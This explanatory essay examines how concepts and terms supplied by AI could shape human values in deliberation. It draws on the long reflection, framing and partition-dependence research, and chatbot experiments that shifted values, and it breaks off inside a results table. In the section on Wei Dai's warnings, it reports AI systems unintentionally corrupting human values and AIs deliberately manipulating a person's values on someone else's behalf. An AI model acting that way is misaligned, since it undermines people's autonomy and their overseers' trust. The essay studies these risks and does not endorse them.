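# How concepts introduced by AI could reshape human values during deliberation

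## Why people might deliberate about values with concepts supplied by AI

People discuss what is good or right using concepts such as person, cruelty, consent and death. A concept groups things together and guides what people notice and infer about them. The concept "weed", for example, groups plants that a botanist would put in quite different families, and a gardener who has the concept spots those plants first and expects them to spread. People get most concepts from other people, through parents, schools, courts and books, but an AI system can also be the source. It may coin a word, use an old word in a new sense, or divide a problem into categories that nobody in the conversation had used before. An AI-introduced concept is one that enters a deliberation in this way.

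An AI system trained on many examples also learns internal distinctions that help it predict or act. Each such distinction is a machine concept, whether or not any human language has a word for it. An idea that a chatbot introduces may be an ordinary human one, and people may never encounter some machine concepts. It is an open question how many machine concepts people could translate into their own terms.

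Where people get their concepts matters most when they are about to make irreversible choices. Several philosophers have proposed that humanity take time to work out its values before making such choices, and most of these philosophers expect AI to help.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. He described what he calls the long reflection in an interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. It would then try to find out what is of value before settling other star systems or building any one particular kind of civilization. He imagined perhaps 10 billion people working on the question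 for 10,000 years.

His main reason is the record of moral error. Kant argued early for universal democracy, but also thought that women had no place in civil society and that some races had more moral worth than others. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces MacAskill's example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious and still defended slavery. If such able people were confidently wrong about so much, the present generation has probably made equally serious mistakes, and a civilization that expanded before reflecting would take its mistakes with it.

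MacAskill also argues that humanity may last for billions of years, so ten thousand years of thought is about as large a share of its future as a few minutes is of a person's life. Most people would spend at least a few minutes thinking before choosing a career. Small errors could also have serious consequences. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, he compares two similar views, that one should satisfy as many preferences as possible and that one should produce as much pleasure as possible. Today they support much the same actions, because people mostly want what improves their experience. If technology could rearrange matter at will, the best world under one view might look nothing like the best world under the other.

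In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, who worked with MacAskill on many of these ideas, made the long reflection the second phase of a three-phase plan. As *What is existential security?* describes the plan, humanity first reaches a state where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and then acts on its conclusions. Nobody has settled how long the reflection should last. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, lists figures from "centuries (or more)" to a million years. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill loosens the idea. He says society should aim for any intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, and he treats the long reflection as one proposal for what that state would look like.

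Critics question whether the long reflection is a good idea and whether it is likely to happen. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson called it a spectacularly bad idea. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks a long and careful reflection is not the most likely outcome, and that the outcomes worth worrying about are the ones where careful people never get control. MacAskill more or less agrees about the odds. He told the Future of Life Institute that events were very unlikely to play out as he hopes.

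These doubts are reasons not to count on ten thousand years of global philosophy. They matter less to the question of how AI assistance would affect people's values, because that question also arises in a six-month citizens' assembly that uses a chatbot. Here, "reserved deliberation period" means any stretch of time that people set aside to work out their values before making irreversible choices.

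### Writing the values down first

Instead of waiting, people could try to specify human values through experts, a vote, or a system that studies human behaviour, and engineers would then build AI to follow that specification.

One problem with aligning AI with people's existing preferences is that those preferences may be morally mistaken, which is the concern that motivated the long reflection. MacAskill invites his listeners to imagine the same project a few hundred years ago, when "what do we want?" would have meant "what do white men want?". *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, concludes more generally that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one. Another problem is that people's behaviour is not enough to show what they value. In MacAskill's example, a man robs a shop every morning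 to buy heroin, and a friend would be wrong to infer that heroin would make a good present. The friend needs a view about what is good for the man, which the man's behaviour alone does not provide.

A specification could overcome both of these problems and still fail, because people state their values in terms of how they understand the world, and that understanding can change.

Nearly everyone today would accept the rule "do not cause the death of a person." Whoever writes this rule relies on the fact, too obvious to mention, that each human body has one mind and each mind has one body. When someone dies now, their body stops working, their experience ends, their memories are lost and their family loses a member. Because these losses happen together, the writer never has to decide which of them made the death bad.

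Suppose a company learns to scan a brain and run a working copy of the mind on a computer. Ada has a scan at noon, and the copy starts up remembering her breakfast. At three o'clock the original Ada dies in an accident. The rule fits three readings of what happened. If a person is a living human body, a person has died. If a person is a pattern of memory and character, nobody has died, and Ada has lost three hours of memories. If a person is an unbroken stream of experience, one person has died and another, three hours old, is alive.

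The readings diverge further once a powerful AI has instructions to keep as many people alive as it can. If every running copy counts as a person, the easiest way to comply may be to run a million copies of Ada. If a stored scan counts as survival, the AI could scan everybody and let their bodies die. Both results follow the instructions as written, though most people would find them appalling.

An AI that managed such a world would probably sort it in other terms, such as running processes, stored states, and the time since two copies split. None of these corresponds to "person", so someone has to decide how the word applies. The people who wrote the rule did not decide, because they never saw that there was a choice. If the AI decides by whatever its training happened to favour, it will act on values slightly different from the ones people wrote down. Hospitals have already faced a small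 version of this problem. When ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors and legislators had to decide whether breathing or brain function made the difference between life and death.

A defender of specification can instead specify a procedure. The AI would then follow whatever people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, an idea called coherent extrapolated volition. To MacAskill, this proposal seems under-defined. He says his own preferences are incomplete, almost certainly cyclical and probably contradictory, so nearly all the work is in defining what it means to idealize them. That work looks a lot like deliberation, whether people do it themselves or an AI does it on their behalf.

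### Why waiting does not remove the difficulty

One clear advantage of deliberation over a fixed text is that people can revise their terms as they go. The usual account of how they would do this is reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases, finds where the two clash, and adjusts whichever seems less secure until they fit. For example, someone who believes both that one should always save the most lives and that it would be wrong to kill one man to save five might qualify the principle, or decide that her reaction to the case was a prejudice. MacAskill describes something similar, without adopting it, when he says that on some views ethics resembles linguistics, in that the data are people's intuitions and the theory is the best systematic account of them.

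When people deliberate about values, both their principles and their judgments about particular cases rely on concepts. "Always save the most lives" and "it would be wrong to kill this man" each depend on what counts as a life and what counts as killing. A change in either concept can change the principles and the judgments together, so their continued agreement is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

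The questions that make a reserved deliberation period worth having are unfamiliar. Nobody has lived with copied minds, for example. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, said in a later interview with 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would be like. People in that position will want help from systems that know more about the new situation than they do. MacAskill wants AIs to help by doing moral philosophy, offering arguments and perhaps creating new moral experiences, while people keep the judgement about right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to figure out what is right and then do it.

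This division of labour is sensible, but people could make every judgement themselves and still be judging a question whose terms came from the AI. An argument about copied minds, for example, needs some vocabulary for copies, and the system that understands copying best is the most likely to supply it. People also cannot easily check the terms against results. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about AI philosophers but says the biggest part of the challenge is that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable. An engineer who borrows a bad concept may find out when the bridge sags, but it is much less clear what would reveal a bad concept of a person.

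### Wei Dai's two warnings

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, saw early that AI help could itself be a hazard to values. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He could find five ways for that to happen:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
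- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Dai calls this solving metaphilosophy.
- AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Humanity halts technological progress after AI arrives but before it settles space, and reflects for thousands or millions of years, "maybe with help from AIs".
- AIs stay corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about philosophy to get there in the end.

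Dai thinks something would probably go wrong on each route because of competition, the difficulty of coordinating and the weaknesses of human judgement. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Another suggested that a pretty good future might need much less philosophy. Dai conceded to the second commenter that there was a significant chance of getting lucky, but said he would rather not rely on it.

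Dai's earlier post, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, discusses those weaknesses of human judgement through an analogy with machine learning. A trained system often fails when conditions differ from those of its training, and it can produce absurd outputs from adversarial examples, which are inputs that seem normal. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack similar faults. Even an "aligned" AI, one that sincerely tries to help, could corrupt human values unintentionally. It might give people power faster than their moral development can keep up with, or put them in situations so new that their values give more or less random answers. While working out what people most like, it could in effect be searching for inputs that make their judgement fail. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

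The second neglected problem is that AIs serving someone else may deliberately corrupt a person's values. Dai expects this to be easier to do than to prevent, because attackers can test whether a target has adopted the values they wanted, while defenders have to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, which nobody fully knows how to do.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful about the unintentional case. He argued to Dai that overseers who care about philosophy will think about value drift, since people already do, and that a corrigible AI with cautious overseers would take care not to cause it. Dai answered that the AI would have to ask its overseers many questions, and that the questions themselves might corrupt them. Shah wondered why the AI could not hold back the risky questions until it had helped people build a theory of corruption. Much then depends on whether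 such an AI could help with that sort of philosophy, which they did not settle.

Neither man offered measurements, and the comparison with machine learning is only an analogy. People can stop, notice that they are confused and reason explicitly, which has worked well in many settings that instinct did not prepare them for. Still, Dai's argument undermines the assumption that good intentions in the AI would be enough. His list covers power, situations, options and arguments but does not single out concepts. His case of values that no longer apply comes close, because people whose old concepts no longer work are most likely to accept new ones from whoever has some.

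### Concepts, facts, arguments and recommendations

A concept supplier is any AI system, person or institution that provides the terms and categories used in a deliberation. Supplying concepts is easy to confuse with other kinds of help. To return to Ada, suppose that two copies of her are running, the company wants to switch one off, and a committee consults an AI about whether to allow it.

The AI might report that the copies split eleven minutes ago and share every earlier memory, a fact that an engineer could check. It might argue that death is bad because of what it takes from someone, that switching off one copy takes away only eleven minutes, and that the harm is therefore slight. The committee can dispute either premise or the inference. The AI might recommend allowing the switch-off, and the committee can refuse. When the AI argues or recommends something in order to change the committee's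 mind, it is using overt persuasion, meaning that it openly promotes a conclusion and its listeners know which one.

Or the AI might only call the two copies "branches" of Ada, and call switching one off "pruning". It has then given the committee a way to classify the case without making a claim they could check or offering a conclusion they could resist. The members may adopt these terms simply because they need something to call the copies.

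In real conversation, the kinds of help are mixed together. The sentence "The branches split eleven minutes ago" states a fact and also introduces the concept of a branch. A committee that asks the engineer about it will learn only whether the figure of eleven minutes is right. A member could confirm that figure, reject the argument, vote against the recommendation and still call the two Adas branches afterwards.

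## How a supplied concept changes a conclusion without an argument

Words like "branch" and "pruning" can change what a committee decides even if nobody argues for anything, because they affect which cases its members group together, what they notice and infer, how they feel, and which questions they think to ask. These effects overlap, but they are easier to follow one at a time.

### From a word to a verdict

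Most people believe they should treat like cases alike, so the way someone groups cases affects which decisions look consistent. Suppose a hospital ethics panel asks an AI to summarise its past cases. In some, a patient asked doctors to switch off a ventilator, and in others, a patient asked for a lethal injection. The AI might file all these cases under "assisted dying". A panel member who has always accepted the first kind of request and refused the second then finds that she has approved part of a category, and she may feel she ought to approve the rest. If the AI instead files the cases separately, under "refusing treatment" and "requesting death", she feels no such pressure. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the two kinds of case are morally alike, but the panel has heard none of those arguments.

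A concept also directs attention. In *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, Kitsik (2022) discusses philosophers who try to improve people's concepts, a practice called conceptual engineering. One of them, Sally Haslanger, proposed using "woman" and "man" for people whom society puts at a disadvantage or an advantage because of their real or imagined role in reproduction. On one reading, the purpose is to change what people notice. Someone who thought of women and men this way might start to see inequality in an ordinary office meeting.

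In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, Bogard, West and Fox (2026) asked 197 Americans to rate the fairness of eight imaginary societies, each described by the average incomes of its richest, middle and poorest fifths. Participants found a society fairer when the poorest fifth earned twice as much, and less fair when the richest fifth did. Doubling the income of the middle fifth, from $60,000 to $120,000, made no significant difference. People who said they cared about a strong middle class were no more sensitive to its income. In another experiment, with 868 participants, highlighting the middle rows of a table in yellow changed the ratings much more than highlighting the top and bottom rows. This suggests that people had overlooked the middle rather than dismissed it on principle. Which people they overlook depends partly on how someone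 has divided the population into groups.

People also use a label to infer things that nobody has told them. Kitsik uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's example of "boche", an old insult for Germans. People who think in terms of this word readily infer "he is cruel" from "he is German" without asking whether Germans are crueller than other people. A careful definition does not always prevent this. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that scientists who give "innate" a technical meaning still reason with the everyday idea, which combines being typical of a species, being hard to change and having a function. An AI could define "pruning" precisely, as ending one of several running copies, and the committee might still half expect the remaining Ada to be healthier for it, as a rose bush would be.

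Other words describe and judge at once. The philosopher Bernard Williams called the concepts behind them thick. Someone who calls a farmer cruel is saying, roughly, that he makes animals suffer and does not mind, and is also condemning him for it. "Wrong" is a thin term, because it condemns without giving much description. Suppose a son checks his elderly father's bank account every day. Either "protective" or "controlling" might fit what he does, and if an AI's case summary uses one of these words, a social worker who reads it receives a partial judgment of the son along with the description.

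Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a thick term like "cruel" can be separated from the judgement. If it can, a listener can always ask for the description without the judgement. Those who think it can't argue that only someone who shares the concern behind the word can tell which new cases it covers. If they are right, a panel that gave up the word to stay neutral would also lose some of its ability to recognise cruelty.

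Finally, concepts affect the agenda, because people ask questions in the terms they have. Before American feminists began to speak of "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, a woman whose boss kept touching her could complain of rudeness or unwanted flirting, but it was hard for her to raise the question that tribunals would later ask. New terms can also make a question less likely to come up. A committee discussing which branch to prune will naturally go on to discuss when to do it and who should do it. A member can still ask whether they are about to kill someone, but she has to drop the terms everyone else is using.

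### Same facts, different descriptions

A framing effect is a change in judgement that comes from how someone describes or groups the same facts. The best-known demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), which asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

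Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes, described by how many people would die. Under one programme 400 people would die. Under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman explain that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. The word "saved" makes 200 survivors look like a gain, and "die" makes 400 deaths look like a loss. The same reversal appeared among university faculty and physicians.

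A frame like this may contain an argument. Kitsik reports an objection by the philosopher Neil Levy, who thinks that such framing often gives people an implicit reason. A doctor who tells a patient that 99% of people survive an operation, rather than that 1% die, is in effect recommending it, and a doctor's recommendation is a good reason to have the operation. Levy may be right about many conversations, but the patient is still worse off than if the doctor had recommended the operation openly, because it is harder to ask for the reasons behind unstated advice.

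The objection is weaker against another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which 150 people made two choices side by side. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whether they win or lose. When the experimenters showed the combined outcomes to a different group of 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

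The two-part layout doesn't seem to give anyone a reason to accept $10 less. The experimenters had only presented the problem as two decisions, and most people treated it that way. Adding up the amounts shows that this was a mistake. A committee that votes on "pruning branches" in the morning and on "storing scans" in the afternoon may also have split one decision into two, but it can't use addition to check whether that was a mistake.

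### Longer lists and larger shares

Dividing something into named parts can also make it seem more likely or more deserving. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Unpacking a description into its parts tends to raise the probability people give it. "Heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" covers the same deaths as "natural causes", but the longer description reminds people of possibilities they might have overlooked.

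In a closely related effect called partition dependence, the way a set of options is divided changes how people spread probability, money or choices over it. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) connected this with what they called an ignorance prior, the default judgement that every possibility is equally likely when someone has nothing else to go on. Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* illustrates the effect with the weather. Asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to think of two possibilities and start from one half. Asked whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven days and start from one seventh. People who know something about the weather adjust from there, but often not by enough.

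The effect can be very large when people divide money. In an experiment by Fox, Rebecca Ratner and Daniel Lieb, also from 2005, graduate students advised a university on how to divide financial aid among families with different incomes. One group saw five brackets for incomes up to $75,000 and one for incomes above that. The other group saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The experimenters told both groups that the brackets were arbitrary. The first group gave 95.9% of the aid to families with incomes up to $75,000, while the second gave them 47.7% (reported in Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020, *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*).

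Xing and colleagues repeated the experiment with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had recently demonstrated about admissions and financial aid. The researchers thought that people with strong views might be harder to sway, but the results were almost the same as before (94.7% and 49.4%), and people who received aid themselves were as susceptible as the rest. The researchers then showed another 98 people both lists side by side and assigned each person one list based on the last digit of their student number. Although these participants could see the rival list and that chance had decided which one they used, they still gave the poorer families 93.0% or 51.7%, depending on the list.

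Other replications found smaller effects. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the 2005 experiments with 607 Americans online. The gap between groups in the first experiment fell from 3.54 standard deviations to 2.12, which is still very large for psychology. In the second experiment it fell from 1.34 to 0.43, which is modest. The third experiment also found partition dependence, but did not replicate the original finding that expertise affected it.

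Ding and Feldman repeated some earlier experiments on probability with 603 people. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, a summary for the journal platform that reviewed the work, Espinosa (2025) judged the replication successful overall but noted that most effects were weaker than in the original and two were indistinguishable from zero. Only one experiment had people choose between a fixed option and a riskier one, with a real reward for some of them, and the replication did not consistently support its result. A list can therefore change someone's estimate of a probability without reliably changing what they do.

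One version of partition dependence seems not to exist. Fox, Ratner and Lieb also reported that people spread their choice of sweets across whichever bowls the sweets were in. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018) tested this in three experiments in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* and found that the grouping did not reliably affect what people took. Perhaps this is because people choosing sweets already know which ones they like and don't have to divide anything fairly. If so, people should be most open to influence when they have to divide a fixed total and are unsure of the right answer, as is the case with many questions about values.

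Some of the evidence comes from hiring, a more consequential choice than picking sweets. Ding and Feldman describe a 2020 study by Feng and colleagues in which people chose several candidates from a list of job applicants sorted by gender, nationality or university. The group they chose was more diverse in whichever attribute was used to sort the list. Experienced human resources staff did the same. Whether a workforce should be diverse in gender or in nationality is a moral and political question, and the layout of the list influenced people's answer. Psychologists wrote the lists in all of these studies, so experiments with chatbots are needed to show how much an AI's choice of words matters in conversation.

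### An assembly divides 100 units of protection

A small calculation shows what partition dependence could do to a decision about values. Suppose an assembly has 100 units of legal protection to divide among humans, animals and digital minds, where a unit might be a fixed share of the inspectors' time. After long discussion its considered view is that humans should get 50 units, animals 30 and digital minds 20. Suppose also that the assembly's final judgement is a compromise, halfway between this considered view and an equal split across whatever categories are on the form. In symbols, a group's share is

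share = ½ × V + ½ × 100 × k/n

where V is the number of units that the group gets in the considered view, n is the number of categories on the form and k is the number of those categories that belong to the group.

With three categories on the form, an equal split would give digital minds 33.3 units, so they end up with half of 20 plus half of 33.3, or 26.7. Suppose an AI drafts the form and lists three kinds of digital mind instead of one: copies of human minds, artificial assistants and characters in simulations. With five categories, an equal split would give digital minds 60 units in total, so they end up with half of 20 plus half of 60, or 40.

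| | Considered view | Three categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 41.7 | 35 |
| Animals | 30 | 31.7 | 25 |
| Digital minds | 20 | 26.7 | 40 |

On the longer form, digital minds get twice as much as the assembly thought they should, and more than humans do. Nobody has argued that digital minds matter more. Both forms are accurate and complete.

The half-and-half weight is an assumption, but an experiment by Bogard and colleagues with the same structure suggests it is plausible. They asked 165 Americans to describe their ideal distribution of wealth across five groups. The richest fifth of the population was one of the five groups for some participants and was divided into three of them for others. Participants' ideal share for the richest fifth was 27% in the first case and 48% in the second. An equal split across the groups would have given it 20% and 60%. The share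 therefore rose by 21 of the 40 points that an equal split would have produced, which corresponds to a weight of just over a half on the equal split.

Other experiments imply different weights. When Bogard and colleagues divided the richer half of the population into five groups instead of one, its ideal share rose only from 60% to 68%, which implies a weight of about a quarter. With that weight, digital minds would get 23.3 units on the short form and 30 on the long one. The financial aid results imply a weight of about two thirds, but the formula then fits them only if the considered view gives poorer families more than 100% of the money, which is impossible. The formula only roughly describes how people compromise.

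The assembly's members might reasonably take the three entries as a sign that digital minds are more varied than they had realised and need several kinds of protection. If the AI knows more about digital minds than they do, 40 units could be a better answer than 20. But the formula gives the same 40 units if the AI split the category for no good reason, so the assembly can't tell from the increase alone whether it has learned something.

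Bogard and colleagues found that the way they divided the population made much less difference to how fair people thought the wealth distribution was when they gave each group's average wealth instead of its total. The assembly could try something similar by deciding how much protection each individual should get and multiplying by the number of individuals. Using averages works for wealth because people agree on how to count Americans. To count digital minds, the assembly would have to decide whether two running copies of Ada are one individual or two, and the concept it relies on to decide may also have come from the AI.

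### Coining, choosing and classifying

An AI can supply a concept by coining a word. Suppose the assembly needs a name for stored scans that are not running, and its AI suggests "dormants". Dormant seeds sprout and hibernating animals wake up, so deleting a dormant may seem like killing someone in their sleep. If the AI had suggested "backups", the assembly might have deleted the scans to save space. Both names reasonably describe a stored scan. The AI does not need to have any view about deletion, because it may have produced the word that its training made most likely in that sentence.

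But new definitions often don't take hold. Kitsik notes that Machery and another philosopher, Eugen Fischer, think people have limited conscious control over the concepts they use. Someone who agrees to use a word in a new sense may keep reasoning with the old one. An AI that announced a new definition of "person" might therefore change people's thinking very little. It could have more influence by using a word like "dormant", because people keep the word's ordinary associations.

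Far more often, an AI chooses among existing words. It does this every time it summarises a document, as with the son who was either protective or controlling. Its choices are likely to follow the habits of the text it learned from. In *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) point out that language models reflect social biases in how people use words and could perpetuate them. They are particularly interested in prototypes, the typical examples that people associate with a concept, such as the woman many people picture when they read "nurse". They also suggest that language models could help to detect and expose this kind of bias, which might help people correct it.

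Journalists' word choices can mislead readers unintentionally. Bogard and colleagues examined 2,958 articles that mentioned economic inequality in eight leading American newspapers in 2020, and found that 74% compared groups of different sizes, such as the richest 1% and the remaining 99%. Journalists presumably do this to show how much the very rich own. But in the experiments, people accepted more inequality when the top of the distribution was divided more finely, so the articles may have had the opposite of the intended effect, even if their figures were accurate. An AI trained on thousands of such articles would probably make the same comparisons and be even less likely to account for their effect.

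An AI can also supply a concept without talking to anyone, by sorting people or cases for an institution. Wang (2026) argues that some machine-learning models construct their own social concepts when they make predictions. These concepts differ from the human versions because developers have to make trade-offs when they build a model. Once in use, they can replace the concepts people had before. In Wang's view, this makes AI models conceptual engineers, and the new concepts can eventually affect who people are, because people understand themselves partly through the categories others apply to them.

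Suppose a city wants a model that identifies children at risk of neglect. Most neglect never gets into official records, but court removals do, so the developers train the model to predict whether a court will remove a child from home within two years. They also have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each child the model misses. An "at-risk child" then means one who resembles the children courts removed in the past. If judges were quicker to remove children from poor families, poverty will be part of that resemblance.

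As long as social workers use the score as one piece of evidence, the model seems to introduce no new concept of risk and to be just an inaccurate guide to the old one. They can visit a family with a high score, find a happy and well-fed child, and conclude that the model made a mistake. But suppose the city later writes the score into its rules, so that any child above a certain number is officially at risk and the family must accept supervision. A visit can no longer show that the classification was wrong, because "at risk" now means having a score above that number. The city has changed its concept of a child at risk even though nobody there argued that it should. This can happen even if the developers had good intentions and the model accurately predicts what courts will do.

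## What experiments with chatbots have measured

Several research teams have had people talk or write with AI systems and measured whether their values or moral judgements changed. The systems' instructions differed widely between teams. One set of chatbots was told to recommend nothing, while another chatbot was given a hidden target for each conversation.

Most of these teams report effect sizes as d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. If d is 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

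### A chatbot that recommends nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for strangers whose dilemmas came from Reddit posts. Each dilemma set the poster's own interests against their ties to other people. In one, the poster could take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner in the city they both liked. Each participant advised on three dilemmas. After each one, they read short descriptions of people with different values and rated, from 1 to 6, how much they resembled each person.

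Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 50 participants talked to ChatGPT, 50 to Claude and 50 to Gemini. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing and ended once the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The researchers told the chatbots not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma, and named no values in the instructions. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the post.

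To measure priorities, the researchers first subtracted each person's average rating, since someone who rates everything 5 has the same priorities as someone who rates everything 3. They then calculated

personal focus = (4O + 3E)/7 − (5C + 5T)/10

where O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (achievement and power), C is conservation (tradition and security) and T is self-transcendence (concern for other people and for nature). The weights are the numbers of questions about each. A positive score means that someone gives more weight to their own interests than to their relations with others.

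All four groups started below zero. After the second dilemma, the three groups that had talked to a chatbot were above zero, having gained 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the group that only read (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Higher self-enhancement accounted for the shift. Raw ratings for self-transcendence, which reflect caring about others, fell only slightly, by at most 0.2 points.

The difference between the chatbot groups and the readers had disappeared by the third dilemma. Scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and the readers' scores rose by 0.11, which accounted for roughly a third of the narrowing. A short-lived shift can still matter if people decide while it lasts, and an assembly that voted at the end of an afternoon with a chatbot would be voting before the shift had faded.

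The cause of the shift is unclear. Rahman and colleagues suspect that commercial chatbots lean towards the values of rich Western countries, where people put more weight on autonomy and achievement. That would explain why three companies' products moved people in the same direction. However, the values of participants who borrowed more of their chatbot's wording did not detectably shift more. The conversations also added about four minutes to the task, and the extra time spent thinking about someone's career might raise anyone's interest in achievement. A group that spent the same time thinking alone would have helped to settle this, but everyone in the second round either talked to an AI or read AI-written text.

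Even so, this experiment comes closer than the others to testing an AI that supplies concepts without arguing for a conclusion. To say what is worth weighing, a chatbot has to divide the dilemma into considerations and name each one. It can do that in many ways without recommending anything.

### Suggestions that seem balanced

Autocomplete can favour one side of an issue without any conversation. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote short essays on public questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one answer. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and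 the tool suggested adding that America should make the death penalty illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

Afterwards, the participants rated their own position from 1 to 5. Those who had used the biased tool rated themselves almost half a point closer to the side it favored than those who had written without it. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. This comparison is weaker than the main one, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

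About three quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers also tried warnings, including one similar to the notice under many chatbots that the system can make mistakes, but these did not reduce the effect. This is discouraging for safeguards that consist only of a label. A reader who knows that a tool may be wrong will look for false statements, but the suggestion about the death penalty contains nothing obviously false. It classifies execution as cruel and unusual punishment, a respectable legal position, and leaves out the case for classifying it differently.

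Participants in the other experiments showed equally little sign of noticing anything. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to rate the chatbot on seven measures, including intelligence, likeability and how much they trusted it. All three chatbots scored well, and the ratings did not reliably predict whose values had changed.

Rahman and colleagues also report that in the autocomplete experiments, the interactive tool shifted attitudes more than the same suggestions did when people simply read them as text. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, the two versions should have had about the same effect. Perhaps people pay more attention to a sentence that might become their own, or perhaps they come to believe what they find themselves writing. Either explanation would apply to new terms as well as arguments, because people who deliberate with an AI also have to put their views into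 words.

### Twenty dilemmas with a principled chatbot

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build two chatbots that reasoned from opposing moral theories. The deontological chatbot judged actions by rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming the innocent, while the utilitarian one judged them by how much they improved overall well-being.

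The researchers wanted to measure people's leanings towards each theory separately. Two people may both accept killing one person to save five, but for different reasons. One may care a great deal about the five, while the other may not be much bothered by killing. To separate these leanings, the researchers used process dissociation, a method the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced to this field in 2013, which relies on pairs of cases. In ten dilemmas, doing harm produces a better overall result, so the two theories conflict. In ten others, a similar harm achieves too little to be worth it, so both theories condemn it.

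Let R₁ be the share of harmful acts that someone rejects when harm would not be worth it, and R₂ the share they reject when harm would do more good. The method assumes that people reject a harm either because the balance of results is bad or, when results do not drive their answer, because they object to harm as such. This gives a utilitarian score U and a deontological score D:

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

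Two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, each reject four of the ten harms that would do more good. Anna also rejects nine of the ten pointless harms. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and her D is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, so she dislikes harm but accepts it for a good enough result. Ben rejects only five of the ten pointless harms, which gives him a U of 0.1 and a D of about 0.44. He is less troubled by harm. Anna and Ben would have scored the same on a survey that used only the first kind of dilemma. D can't be calculated for someone whose answers are perfectly utilitarian, because 1 − U is then zero, and the researchers had to exclude a few such people.

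In Study 1, 124 participants answered all twenty dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, exchanging two or three messages per dilemma, and then answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered a third time without AI. The researchers put the scores on a common scale where one unit is roughly a standard deviation.

| Average score | Before | After the chatbot | Two weeks later |
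|---|---|---|---|
| **Deontological chatbot** | | | |
| Deontological leaning | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Utilitarian leaning | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| **Utilitarian chatbot** | | | |
| Deontological leaning | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian leaning | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

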